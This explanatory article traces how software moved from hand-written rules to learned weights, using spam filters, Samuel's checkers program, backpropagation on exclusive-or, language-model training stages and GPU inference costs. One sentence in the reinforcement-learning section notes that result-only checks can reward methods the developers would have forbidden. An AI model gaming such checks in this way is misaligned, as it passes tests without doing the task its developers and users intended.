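# Deep learning, cognitive computing and the shift from hand-programmed to learned systems

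## Hand-programmed and learned systems

For most of the history of computing, programmers worked out what a machine should do in each situation and wrote the instructions themselves. A large and growing part of software is now learned from examples. Its makers gather the examples, choose a measure of success, and let an automatic procedure adjust a set of numbers until the machine's outputs do well by that measure. The most successful version of this is deep learning, which stacks many layers of simple arithmetic and is used in today's speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots. The change has gone by several names. IBM promoted the term "cognitive computing" for systems that it said learned, reasoned and needed no explicit programming. Others use the terms "Software 2.0" and, more recently, "Software 3.0".

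A hand-programmed system follows instructions that people wrote. A learned system's behaviour comes mainly from numbers that an algorithm has adjusted to fit training data, the examples from which the system learns. Both are software. Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026) point out in *Wasted large language models* that a trained model still amounts to low-level instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, which the computer executes like any others.

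### Two spam filters

Spam filtering is a good example of the difference between hand-programmed and learned systems. The programmer Paul Graham built a filter of each kind and wrote about the results.

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter maintained by the Apache Software Foundation, uses hand-written rules. One of them, DEAR_FRIEND, is a one-line text pattern, `/^\s*Dear Friend\b/i`, which matches text that opens with "Dear Friend", regardless of capitalization. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Writing and Testing New Rules*, the filter searches each message for the pattern and, if it finds a match, adds the rule's score to the message's total. By default, the filter marks a message as spam when its total reaches 5 points.

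The line itself contains the knowledge behind such a rule. Someone had seen enough spam to find "Dear Friend" suspicious, and anyone who can read the notation can tell which messages the rule will match.

Such rules work well at first. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) found that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He then spent about six months writing more rules. The last few percent of spam were very hard to recognise, and each time he made the filter stricter, it threw away more legitimate mail, which for most users is a far worse error than letting an advertisement through.

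People usually repair a hand-programmed system by finding the rule responsible for an error and changing it. In a support-forum thread, *DEAR_SOMETHING marked as SPAM*, a mail administrator complained that every message opening with "Dear ..." received 4 points, 2 from each of two overlapping rules, which left it one point short of the spam folder before the filter checked anything else. Another user pointed him to the configuration file where he could change the scores. Such a change affects only the messages that match the rule, but it helps spammers who write "Dear Sir" as much as it helps legitimate senders.

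Graham's other filter contained no list of suspicious phrases at all. He started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones, already sorted, and had the computer count how often each word occurred in each pile. From the counts it worked out, for every word, the probability that a message containing it was spam:

$$p = \frac{b/n_b}{b/n_b + 2g/n_g}$$

Here $b$ and $g$ are the number of times the word occurs in the spam and in the good mail, and $n_b$ and $n_g$ are the number of messages in each pile. The full version also ignores rare words and keeps every probability between 0.01 and 0.99. Suppose each pile has 4,000 messages, and a word occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the good mail. Then $b/n_b$ is 0.05, $2g/n_g$ is 0.005, and $p$ is about 0.91.

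For each new message, the filter picks out the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

If $P$ exceeds 0.9, the filter treats the message as spam. Words that suggest legitimate mail count as much as words that suggest spam. In Graham's borderline example, the words included "madam" and "promotion" at 0.99 and "shortest" at 0.047, and $P$ came out at 0.9027. The formula treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, although words in real language depend on one another. Even so, Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no good mail lost.

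Graham supplied the sorted mail and the formula, and the filter calculated the table of numbers that holds its knowledge. The table showed that "ff0000", the code for bright red in a web page, was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term. It also included words that indicated innocent mail. In his rule-based filter, Graham had kept a list of words, such as "Lisp" (a programming language), that would let a message straight through, and had thought this clever. The table had the same effect without the list, and included many words he had not thought of.

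A person corrects a learned spam filter by giving it another example. One spam got past Graham's filter because it happened to be full of words from his own correspondence: "perl", "python", and a friend's surname. The filter had no faulty line to correct, so his answer was a second delete button, delete-as-spam, which would add the message to the spam pile so that its words counted against similar messages. This kind of correction is less exact than an edit, since it shifts the probability of every word in the message and therefore the score of any later mail containing those words, but it is much less work. When spammers began writing words with a zero in place of the letter o, the new spelling became strong evidence of spam as soon as a few such messages had reached the spam pile, whereas someone relying on rules had to notice the trick and write a pattern for it.

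A filter needs to work on future mail. Performance on inputs that were not in the training data is called generalisation, and it distinguishes learning from storage. A program that stored all 8,000 messages and looked for exact copies would make no mistakes on those messages but would be nearly useless on new ones. Graham counted his success rates himself, from his own mailbox, using a table built from his own mail, so they are poor evidence of how well the filter would work for anyone else. He acknowledged this and proposed that each user have a separate table.

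### From word scores to neural networks

People write the patterns that the spam filter SpamAssassin looks for, but a fitting procedure sets most of the scores, including the 2 points it adds for "Dear (something)". Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* gives DEAR_FRIEND a score of 2.683, 2.604, 1.801 or 2.577, depending on how the administrator has set up the filter. According to comments in the file, the developers ran the rules over collected mail and fitted the scores to keep errors low, aiming for roughly one false alarm in 2,500 good messages. Some rules receive very low scores, such as LOW_PRICE, which gets 0.161 in one set-up but 1.464 in another.

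According to Apache SpamAssassin's wiki, the developers did the fitting up to version 3.0.0 with a genetic algorithm, a search that produces new candidates from the best of the old ones. They then changed to a perceptron, which did the same job much faster. A perceptron is about the smallest possible neural network, and most of the vocabulary of deep learning already applies to it.

It is a single arithmetic unit that takes a list of inputs (here, a 1 for each rule that matched the message and a 0 for each that did not). It multiplies each input by an adjustable number, called a weight or parameter, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve that converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the unit's outputs are on the training data. Training means changing the weights to lower the loss, in this case by gradient descent,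 a method of repeated small corrections.

A neural network joins many such units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Its architecture consists of the number of layers, their widths and the pattern of connections. People choose the architecture before training starts, and training does not change it. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. It has the same kinds of parts as the spam perceptron, but vastly more of them. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026), a guide for lay readers, describes GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as 577 grids of numbers containing 175 billion weights in total. The first grid has 50,257 rows, one for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, and 12,288 columns. The weights stay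 fixed after training, and every user's text passes through the same ones.

Large learned systems differ from small ones in kind, or at least in what a person can learn from their individual numbers. Graham could look up "republic" in his table, see that it scored high, and trace the score to the Nigerian scam letters in his spam pile. A single weight in GPT-3 usually has no such meaning by itself.

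### Where the idea came from

Learning machines are about as old as computers. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed what people now call the Turing test, treated building an intelligent machine as mainly a programming problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and suggested building a program like a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Researchers now choose and train architectures in a similar way. Turing had also experimented with teaching by reward and punishment signals, but he thought his method too unorthodox to call the result a success.

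Arthur Samuel got much further with checkers at IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) claimed that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who programmed it. His program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel wrote the 38 features himself, 16 of which were in use at any one time, but the program learned the weights from play. After each move it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it obtained by looking further ahead, treated the difference as an error in the earlier score, and adjusted the weights accordingly. After 28 games against a copy of itself, the program had improved from extremely poor play to what Samuel reported as "a better-than-average player". However, the learning was erratic, and the program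 still could not win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner.

Two of Samuel's difficulties have lasted. He had to fix one term by hand, the advantage in pieces, because it set the program's goal. If its sign were reversed, the program would learn to lose its pieces. People who train systems still have to specify what counts as success. The second difficulty was that expert players seemed to use concepts he could not define well enough to program, and he found no satisfactory way to have the machine invent features for itself.

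The expert systems that companies used in the 1980s were programs made of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which "knowledge engineers" obtained from specialists in long interviews. The best-known success was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the parts list for each computer a customer ordered. It grew to thousands of rules, and a permanent staff had to keep revising them as the products changed. The interviews were slow and expensive, and specialists often could not say how they reached their conclusions. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, called the acquisition of knowledge the field's bottleneck.

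Statistical learning, which gained ground through the 1990s, removes the need to interview experts for their rules. A doctor who cannot state a rule for reading an X-ray can still say which X-rays show a fracture, and a fitting procedure needs only the X-rays and the doctor's answers. By the late 1990s, researchers were training spam filters on hand-sorted mail. But in most such systems, people still decided which features the machine should look at, as Samuel had. Neural networks with many layers can learn the features as well, and they became the standard choice after one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

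### Most systems are mixtures

People wrote parts of all these programs by hand. Samuel wrote the rules of checkers, the look-ahead and the features, and his program learned the weights by playing. People write SpamAssassin's patterns and set its threshold, while its scores are fitted to data. Even Graham's filter depended on numbers he had picked by trial and error: the doubling of the good counts, the 0.4 he gave to any word the filter had never seen, and the limits of 0.01 and 0.99. He also decided what counted as a word. In a follow-up essay, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, he separated words in the subject line from words in the body, so that the filter calculated a probability for each from the data. The spam probability of "free" had been 0.76 wherever it appeared, and it became 0.98 in a subject line and 0.65 in the body.

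A modern language model also depends on work done by hand. People write the training code, design the architecture, select the text and decide what the loss measures. They also write the software around the network, which takes in the user's request, runs the arithmetic and handles the output. So "learned" is a matter of degree. It means that most of a system's behaviour comes from training, and in a chatbot nearly all of what a user would want explained comes from the weights.

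Turing recognised early that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computation, where the aim is a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Hand-written programs can also be hard to predict. In the same paper, Turing describes a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would respond to a number they had not tried. Turing could still consult the program he had written, but a person who trains a network has only the weights to consult.

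Learned systems raise three questions. The first is how training produces a program that nobody wrote, and what the machine computes when it runs that program. The second is what people have claimed about these systems, and how much of it was true. The third is how far anyone can predict what a learned system will do, or change it after it has done something wrong.

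## How training replaces writing the program

To train a model, a computer repeats one short calculation many times. It runs the model on some examples (the forward pass), measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), and then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss (the update).

### Training a single weight

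The smallest model that shows all four steps has one weight, $w$, and computes $y = wx$. Suppose the training data are two points, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. Setting $w = 2$ fits both points exactly, but the computer starts from $w = 0$.

In the forward pass the model outputs 0 for both points, where the data have 2 and 4. The loss here is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences:

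$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2\right] = 2.5\,(w-2)^2$$

At $w = 0$ this comes to 10. The gradient is the slope of the loss, $\partial L/\partial w = 5(w-2)$, which is $-10$ at the start. A negative slope means that raising $w$ lowers the loss. The update rule is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a step size that people choose. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first update takes $w$ from 0 to $0 - 0.1 \times (-10) = 1$.

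| Updates so far | $w$ | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | −1.25 |

Each update halves the weight's distance to 2. After a few more updates, the model almost exactly doubles its input, though nobody wrote an instruction to do so. The step size $\eta$ affects whether the weight reaches 2 and how quickly. At $\eta = 0.2$, the first update would land exactly on 2. At 0.4, the weight would jump back and forth between 0 and 4 forever, and above 0.4 the jumps would grow.

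Large models use refinements of the same rule. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a language model with 32 billion weights, released along with its data and code. The learning rate peaked at 0.0006 and then fell to about a tenth of that. Each update used a fresh batch of about 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), because computing the loss on all the data for every step would take far too long. Training on 5.5 trillion tokens therefore took more than 600,000 updates.

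### What a hidden layer adds

A single weighted sum cannot compute some very simple functions. The standard example is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, shows that the best model of the form $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ has both weights set to zero and outputs 0.5 for every input. The weighted sum fails because the output has to rise with $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 0 and fall with $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1, but the weight on $x_2$ is the same in both cases.

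Two units between the input and the output solve the problem. Each computes a weighted sum and passes it through a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | First unit | Second unit | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
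| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

These two units form a hidden layer, so called because the training data contain no values for them. The first counts how many inputs are on, and the second is positive only when both are. Exclusive-or is a weighted sum of these two quantities, though not of the inputs themselves. Without the bend in relu, the formula would simplify to $2 - x_1 - x_2$, which is another weighted sum of the inputs and gives the wrong answer for $(0,0)$.

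People picked those weights by hand. Grabocka's (2017) lecture slides, *Deep Forward Networks*, introduce them with the words "Suppose I magically found out that". Training has to find weights that work, and according to the textbook, it would seldom arrive at such clean whole numbers.

### Backpropagation

The exclusive-or network has nine adjustable numbers: four weights from the inputs to the hidden units, two from the hidden units to the output, and a constant for each of the three units. The update rule needs a gradient for each. The gradients for the output weights are no harder to compute than before. Those for the hidden weights are harder, because the examples give the right value for the output but not for the hidden units.

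Backpropagation gets the missing gradients from the chain rule of calculus: if $a$ affects $b$ and $b$ affects $c$, the effect of $a$ on $c$ is the product of the two effects. Suppose the network above is correct except that the second hidden unit's output weight is −1, where it should be −2. On the input $(1,1)$ the hidden units produce 2 and 1, and the network outputs $2 - 1 = 1$. The right answer is 0, so the squared error is 1. The calculation then runs backwards from the output:

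- The error changes with the output at a rate of $2(y - 0) = 2$.
- The output changes with each output weight at a rate equal to the hidden unit's value, so the gradients for those weights are $2 \times 2 = 4$ and $2 \times 1 = 2$.
- The output changes with the second hidden unit at a rate equal to its output weight, −1. That unit in turn changes with its weight from $x_1$ at a rate of 1. The gradient for this hidden weight is therefore $2 \times (-1) \times 1 = -2$.

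In a deeper network, the computer repeats this process layer by layer, reusing at each layer what it calculated for the layer above.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the faulty weight moves from −1 to −1.2, which is the right direction. The other output weight was already correct, but it drops from 1 to 0.6 because a smaller value there would also have reduced the error on this input. Training on the inputs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ will push it up again. A programmer who had found the wrong number would have changed it and left the other eight alone. Gradient descent instead adjusts every weight that contributed to the error, without identifying which one is wrong. If it reaches the right values, it does so by combining conflicting adjustments from many examples.

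Backpropagation is practical because it needs relatively little computation. Estimating the same gradients by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take 175 billion extra runs per update for a model the size of GPT-3. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) pointed out that the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently developed similar procedures.

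Backpropagation is not guaranteed to succeed, because the weights in a network with hidden layers can settle in a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse even though a better solution exists further away. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and in two runs the network got stuck with an output of 0.5 for two of the four inputs. They found such cases rare in this and other problems. In one successful run, after 558 passes through the four examples, the hidden unit switched on when neither input was on. This was roughly the mirror image of the solution the researchers had drawn by hand.

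Arthur Samuel had found no satisfactory way for his checkers program to invent its own features. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) showed in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that hidden units could do so. They used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The trees held 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship such as father or aunt, and a second person. Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to name the second person. Each person had a separate input unit, which carried no information about nationality, age or parents.

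After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, one hidden unit separated the English from the Italians, another encoded each person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right, though four is a tiny test. The features are more interesting, because the training data didn't label anyone's generation. Training produced these features because they helped reduce the error.

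### Data, loss and architecture as a specification

The people who train a system specify an architecture, a loss and a set of data instead of writing instructions. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* compares these to source code, which training compiles into a finished program.

The architecture determines which programs a network can learn. A network without a hidden layer cannot learn exclusive-or, however much data it is trained on. Developers choose architectures partly by experiment and partly by precedent. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the depth and width of each one. For three of them, the developers reused the depth and width of existing Qwen3 models as an established starting point. The largest has 61 layers and about 375 billion weights. Most of its layers contain 192 small sub-networks,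 of which eight process any given token, along with one that processes every token. The developers chose the number of sub-networks, and training determined what each one does.

When examples with the same input have different outputs, the choice of loss determines which answer the model learns. Suppose three examples have the input $x = 1$ and the outputs 2, 2 and 8. Training a model $y = wx$ to minimise the squared error gives $w = 4$, the average of the outputs. Minimising the absolute error instead gives $w = 2$, the middle value. Someone who wants a typical value but uses squared error will get a poor result, even if training minimises that error exactly.

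The training data specifies most of what a learned system does, and preparing it can involve as many decisions as writing a program. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed 84.6% of them using hand-written filters for spam, odd lengths and repetition, and a trained classifier that picked out English text. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion documents. The team then sorted these into 480 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 20 quality levels.

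To decide how much to take from each source, the team trained many small models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicted test results from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. In the final data, 76% of the tokens came from web pages, about 14% from academic documents, 7% from program code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The 409 billion tokens of code were drawn from a pool of only 137 billion, so the model saw much of it several times.

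Learned systems also made some of these decisions. The quality score came from a small classifier. The team trained it with chatbot conversations and answered questions as examples of good text, and ordinary web text as examples of bad text. To keep out bank statements and similar documents, people decided to include only types of documents meant for the public, and a language model applied that rule to millions of files. So even the specification of a learned system can contain parts that nobody wrote out in full.

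### The stages of training a language model

Developers train a language model in several stages, each of which starts from the weights that the last one produced and changes the data, the loss or both. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. For a passage of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

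where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. The text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label anything, and that is why developers can use trillions of tokens. The largest *K2-Horizon* model saw 15.1 trillion in this stage. The corpus included a large share of synthetic text, generated for the purpose by other models.

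This loss measures only how well the model predicts the text its developers collected. It does not specify how the model should make those predictions or what it should do for a user. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that pretraining supplies broad knowledge but does not ensure that a model will follow instructions. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, a pretrained model treats an instruction as text to continue. It may well follow a question with another question, as if it were completing a quiz sheet.

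Before developers deal with that, they usually continue the same kind of training on more carefully chosen text. Olmo 3 trained on 100 billion tokens at this stage, with extra mathematics, code and question-answering, and some worked instructions. *K2-Horizon* trained on about 1.9 trillion, including records of agents at work. The boundary between learning to predict text and learning to behave is therefore less sharp than the stages' names suggest.

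In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of requests with good responses. The loss is the same formula, but it usually counts only the tokens of the response. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained a small predecessor of Olmo 3, lists this response-only loss among its settings. The examples specify the form of a conversation and show what good answers look like in the cases they cover. They specify the wording too narrowly, because the loss compares the model's predictions with one particular response and counts an equally good answer in other words as an error. They also don't show how to answer requests unlike any of them, so the model's response to such requests depends on how it generalises.

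Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of a single right answer. In the usual version, people say which of several responses they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, which needs less computing, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. A comparison records which response is better but not why, so the model might pick up on accuracy, tone or mere length. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on preference training, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip this stage.

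Many developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only tasks with an unambiguous test of correctness, to avoid relying on a reward model whose mistakes could have overwhelmed the learning signal. A hand-written program thus defines success, much as the rules of checkers did for Samuel.

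In one common form of the method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why *What Broke & Why* says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", and why the earlier stages have to produce a model that succeeds at least some of the time.

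The checker usually tests only the result, not how the model reached it. The model can therefore find methods that no demonstration contained, but training also rewards any method that passes the check, including ones the developers would have forbidden had they thought of them.

The order of the stages varies. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the developers began with reinforcement learning, training five separate copies, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included declining to answer when appropriate). Combining the weights of the five into a single model took a few minutes and kept most of the gains. The combined model performed poorly in tests with some unfamiliar agent software, so the developers added a last round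 of fine-tuning on demonstrations aimed at that weakness. Long training on agent tasks left two smaller models, with 3.7 and 7 billion weights, prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the developers collected examples of the loops and trained the models to prefer other continuations.

This work is largely experimental. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of the later stages is underdeveloped, and they ran each stage several times with different settings to see which worked. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors and cost roughly $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to predicting text, the stage that specifies least about how the model should treat its users.

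### Why the weights carry no explanation

Programmers divide a program into modules, name its parts, and explain their intent in comments. They do this for one another, since the computer doesn't need it. A compiler discards most of this information, but engineers can still consult the source code when something puzzles them. A trained network has no such source code. Its developers can keep the data and the training code, which record what the outputs should be like and how the search for weights proceeded, but neither contains an explanation of how the finished network produces its outputs.

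The loss explains why no such account develops along the way. It depends only on outputs, so two sets of weights with the same outputs have the same loss, however tidy or tangled they are. In the exclusive-or network, one can double all the numbers going into the first hidden unit and halve the weight coming out:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{relu}(2x_1 + 2x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

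Three of the weights are now different, but the network behaves exactly as before. Swapping the two hidden units also leaves its behavior unchanged, and a layer of ten units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. This is one reason a single weight usually means nothing by itself. The nine numbers don't contain the earlier description of the units, that one counts the inputs and the other detects when both are on. People came up with it by looking at the formula.

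Training can also arrive at a different method. The network $y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$ also computes exclusive-or, but does so by measuring how far apart the inputs are. Both this network and the counting network have zero loss on the four examples. For the input $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is not among them, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. The examples don't determine which network training will find, which is how real networks can score alike on a test and still fail on different inputs.

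### Why two runs give different weights

Training has to start from random weights, and its result depends on what those weights are. If both hidden units started with identical weights, they would produce identical outputs, receive identical corrections and stay identical. Together they could do no more than one unit, and a network with only one hidden relu unit cannot compute exclusive-or. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore started their networks from small random weights, and developers still do. The random order of the examples also affects the result, because each update changes the weights from which the next one starts.

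A number called the seed usually controls both. A second run with the same seed, and with every arithmetic operation carried out in the same order, would produce the same weights, so in that sense training is an ordinary deterministic program. But changing the seed produces different weights from the same specification, which programmers don't expect when they compile the same source code twice.

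Experiments have tested how much these differences matter. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports 45 new training runs of small language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights. Apart from a few outlier runs, training followed much the same course whatever the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to the next token. These quickly grew more alike early in training, then moved sharply apart. In larger models they then slowly converged again, faster as size increased, but in the smaller models they never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words.

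Some evidence suggests that the internal organisation is also similar across runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small model's parts respond to different kinds of token. It finds very similar large-scale patterns across several seeds, but examines only one seed closely. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those now in use, though Fehlauer and colleagues' results show a trend with size which suggests that large models may be more alike across runs. Together, this evidence suggests that the individual weights depend largely on chance, while the data and architecture determine much of the broad behaviour, least reliably for rare cases that the data barely cover.

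## What the machine computes when it runs a neural network

Inference means running a trained network on new inputs. Its demands on a processor are quite different from those of an ordinary program.

To apply SpamAssassin's DEAR_FRIEND rule, a processor reads a message character by character, and each comparison determines what it does next. If it finds a "D", it checks for an "e"; if not, it moves on. Other parts of the filter decode the message, search its headers and look up scores. Most hand-written programs similarly perform many kinds of small operations on data structured in many ways, and every few instructions they reach a branch, where the processor takes one of two paths.

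A neural network has very few branches. *Software 2.0* describes a typical network as roughly a sandwich of two operations, matrix multiplication and ReLU. Matrix multiplication here means computing many weighted sums together.

### Counting the operations

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the layer needs about 33.6 million operations for a single input.

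A language model contains many such grids. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of a model from Meta with 8 billion weights in 32 layers. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each token enters as a list of 4,096 numbers, and every layer changes the list in two steps:

- Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Three grids of weights turn the token's list into a query, a key and a value. The processor compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far and adds up their values, counting the best matches most. A fourth grid turns the result back into 4,096 numbers. Together the four grids have about 42 million weights.
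- A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. It resembles the hidden layer that solved exclusive-or, but with 14,336 hidden units in place of two. Its three grids have about 176 million weights.

After the last layer, one more grid gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks the next token from these scores, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

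The 32 layers contain about 7 billion weights, and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back contain most of the rest. At two operations per weight, the model needs about 16 billion operations for each token, plus the comparisons in attention. This count applies to a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The largest *K2-Horizon* model runs only a few of its sub-networks for each token, so it needs far fewer operations than a dense model of the same size. Choosing which sub-networks to run is a kind of branch, so even this workload is not perfectly uniform.

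Counting arithmetic operations gives a poor estimate of running time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) measured the training of a layer of BERT, an early transformer, and found that matrix multiplications made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but only 61.0% of the time. The other operations took the remaining 39% because they move a lot of data and do very little arithmetic on it.

### Why memory limits the speed

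Matrix multiplication has the same problem when a model writes text for one person. The weights don't fit in the small, fast memory on the processing chip, so the chip has to read them from a larger memory for every token. At two bytes each, 8 billion weights come to 16 gigabytes.

NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU as able to read 19.2 terabytes a second from memory and to perform 4,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. (A GPU is a graphics processor, now the usual chip for running large networks.) For one token, this gives

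$$t_{\text{memory}} = \frac{16 \times 10^{9}}{19.2 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.83 \text{ ms}, \qquad t_{\text{arithmetic}} = \frac{16 \times 10^{9}}{4 \times 10^{15}} = 0.004 \text{ ms}$$

One user can therefore get at most 1,200 tokens a second from this chip. Its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, so making them faster would have almost no effect on that rate.

Servers use the chip more efficiently by batching, or processing several users' requests together. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can apply that weight to a hundred users' tokens almost as quickly as to one. Rubin can do about 208 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. Each user requires one operation per byte of weights, so arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 208 users. The ratio is similar for other chips. Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks* gives a ratio of about 295 for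 NVIDIA's older H100, and *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives 240 for one of Google's chips.

Users can share the weights but not the keys and values of their own conversations. The server keeps these in a cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, each layer stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. Over 32 layers, at two bytes a number, this is 131,072 bytes per token, or about 1.07 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. The textbook combines all this in a formula for the shortest possible time per step:

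$$t = \frac{B \times C}{M} + \max\left(\frac{2BN}{F},\ \frac{W}{M}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the number of users, $C$ the size of each cache, $M$ the memory bandwidth, $N$ the number of weights, $W$ their size in bytes, and $F$ the operations per second. With Rubin's figures and 8,192 tokens per user, it gives these upper limits:

| Users at once | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
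|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 ms | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| 8 | 1.28 ms | 780 | 6,200 |
| 64 | 4.4 ms | 230 | 14,500 |
| 250 | 15 ms | 67 | 16,700 |

Serving eight users instead of one slows each user's text by less than a third, and the chip produces more than five times as much text in total. Going from 64 users to 250 adds little to the total, because by then the chip spends nearly all its time reading caches. At 250 users, the caches and weights fill almost all of its 288 GB of memory. Real servers are slower than this for any number of users, partly because they never overlap reading and arithmetic perfectly.

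Reading a prompt is much quicker than writing an answer. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together and use each weight many times. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 16 trillion operations, or at least 4 milliseconds, while an answer of the same length takes at least 830 milliseconds. Training is similar to reading. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) explains that it multiplies large, nearly square matrices, which keep the arithmetic units busy.

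Splitting a model across several chips increases the available memory bandwidth, but the chips must then exchange results within every layer. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the delay in these exchanges is a major reason companies don't serve language models much faster. Epoch AI estimates that achievable speed grows only with the cube root of each chip's memory bandwidth.

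### Chips for neural networks

A central processor (CPU) devotes much of its circuitry to running branching code quickly. It predicts which way a branch will go, keeps recently used data close by and runs instructions out of order. Much of this is of little use for a neural network, where the next operation is rarely in doubt. Modular, a software company, contrasts the traditional CPU, which handles one step at a time, with the GPU, which applies a single operation across many threads. Engineers had designed GPUs to draw images, which involves applying the same calculation to millions of pixels, and the design happened to suit neural networks as well.

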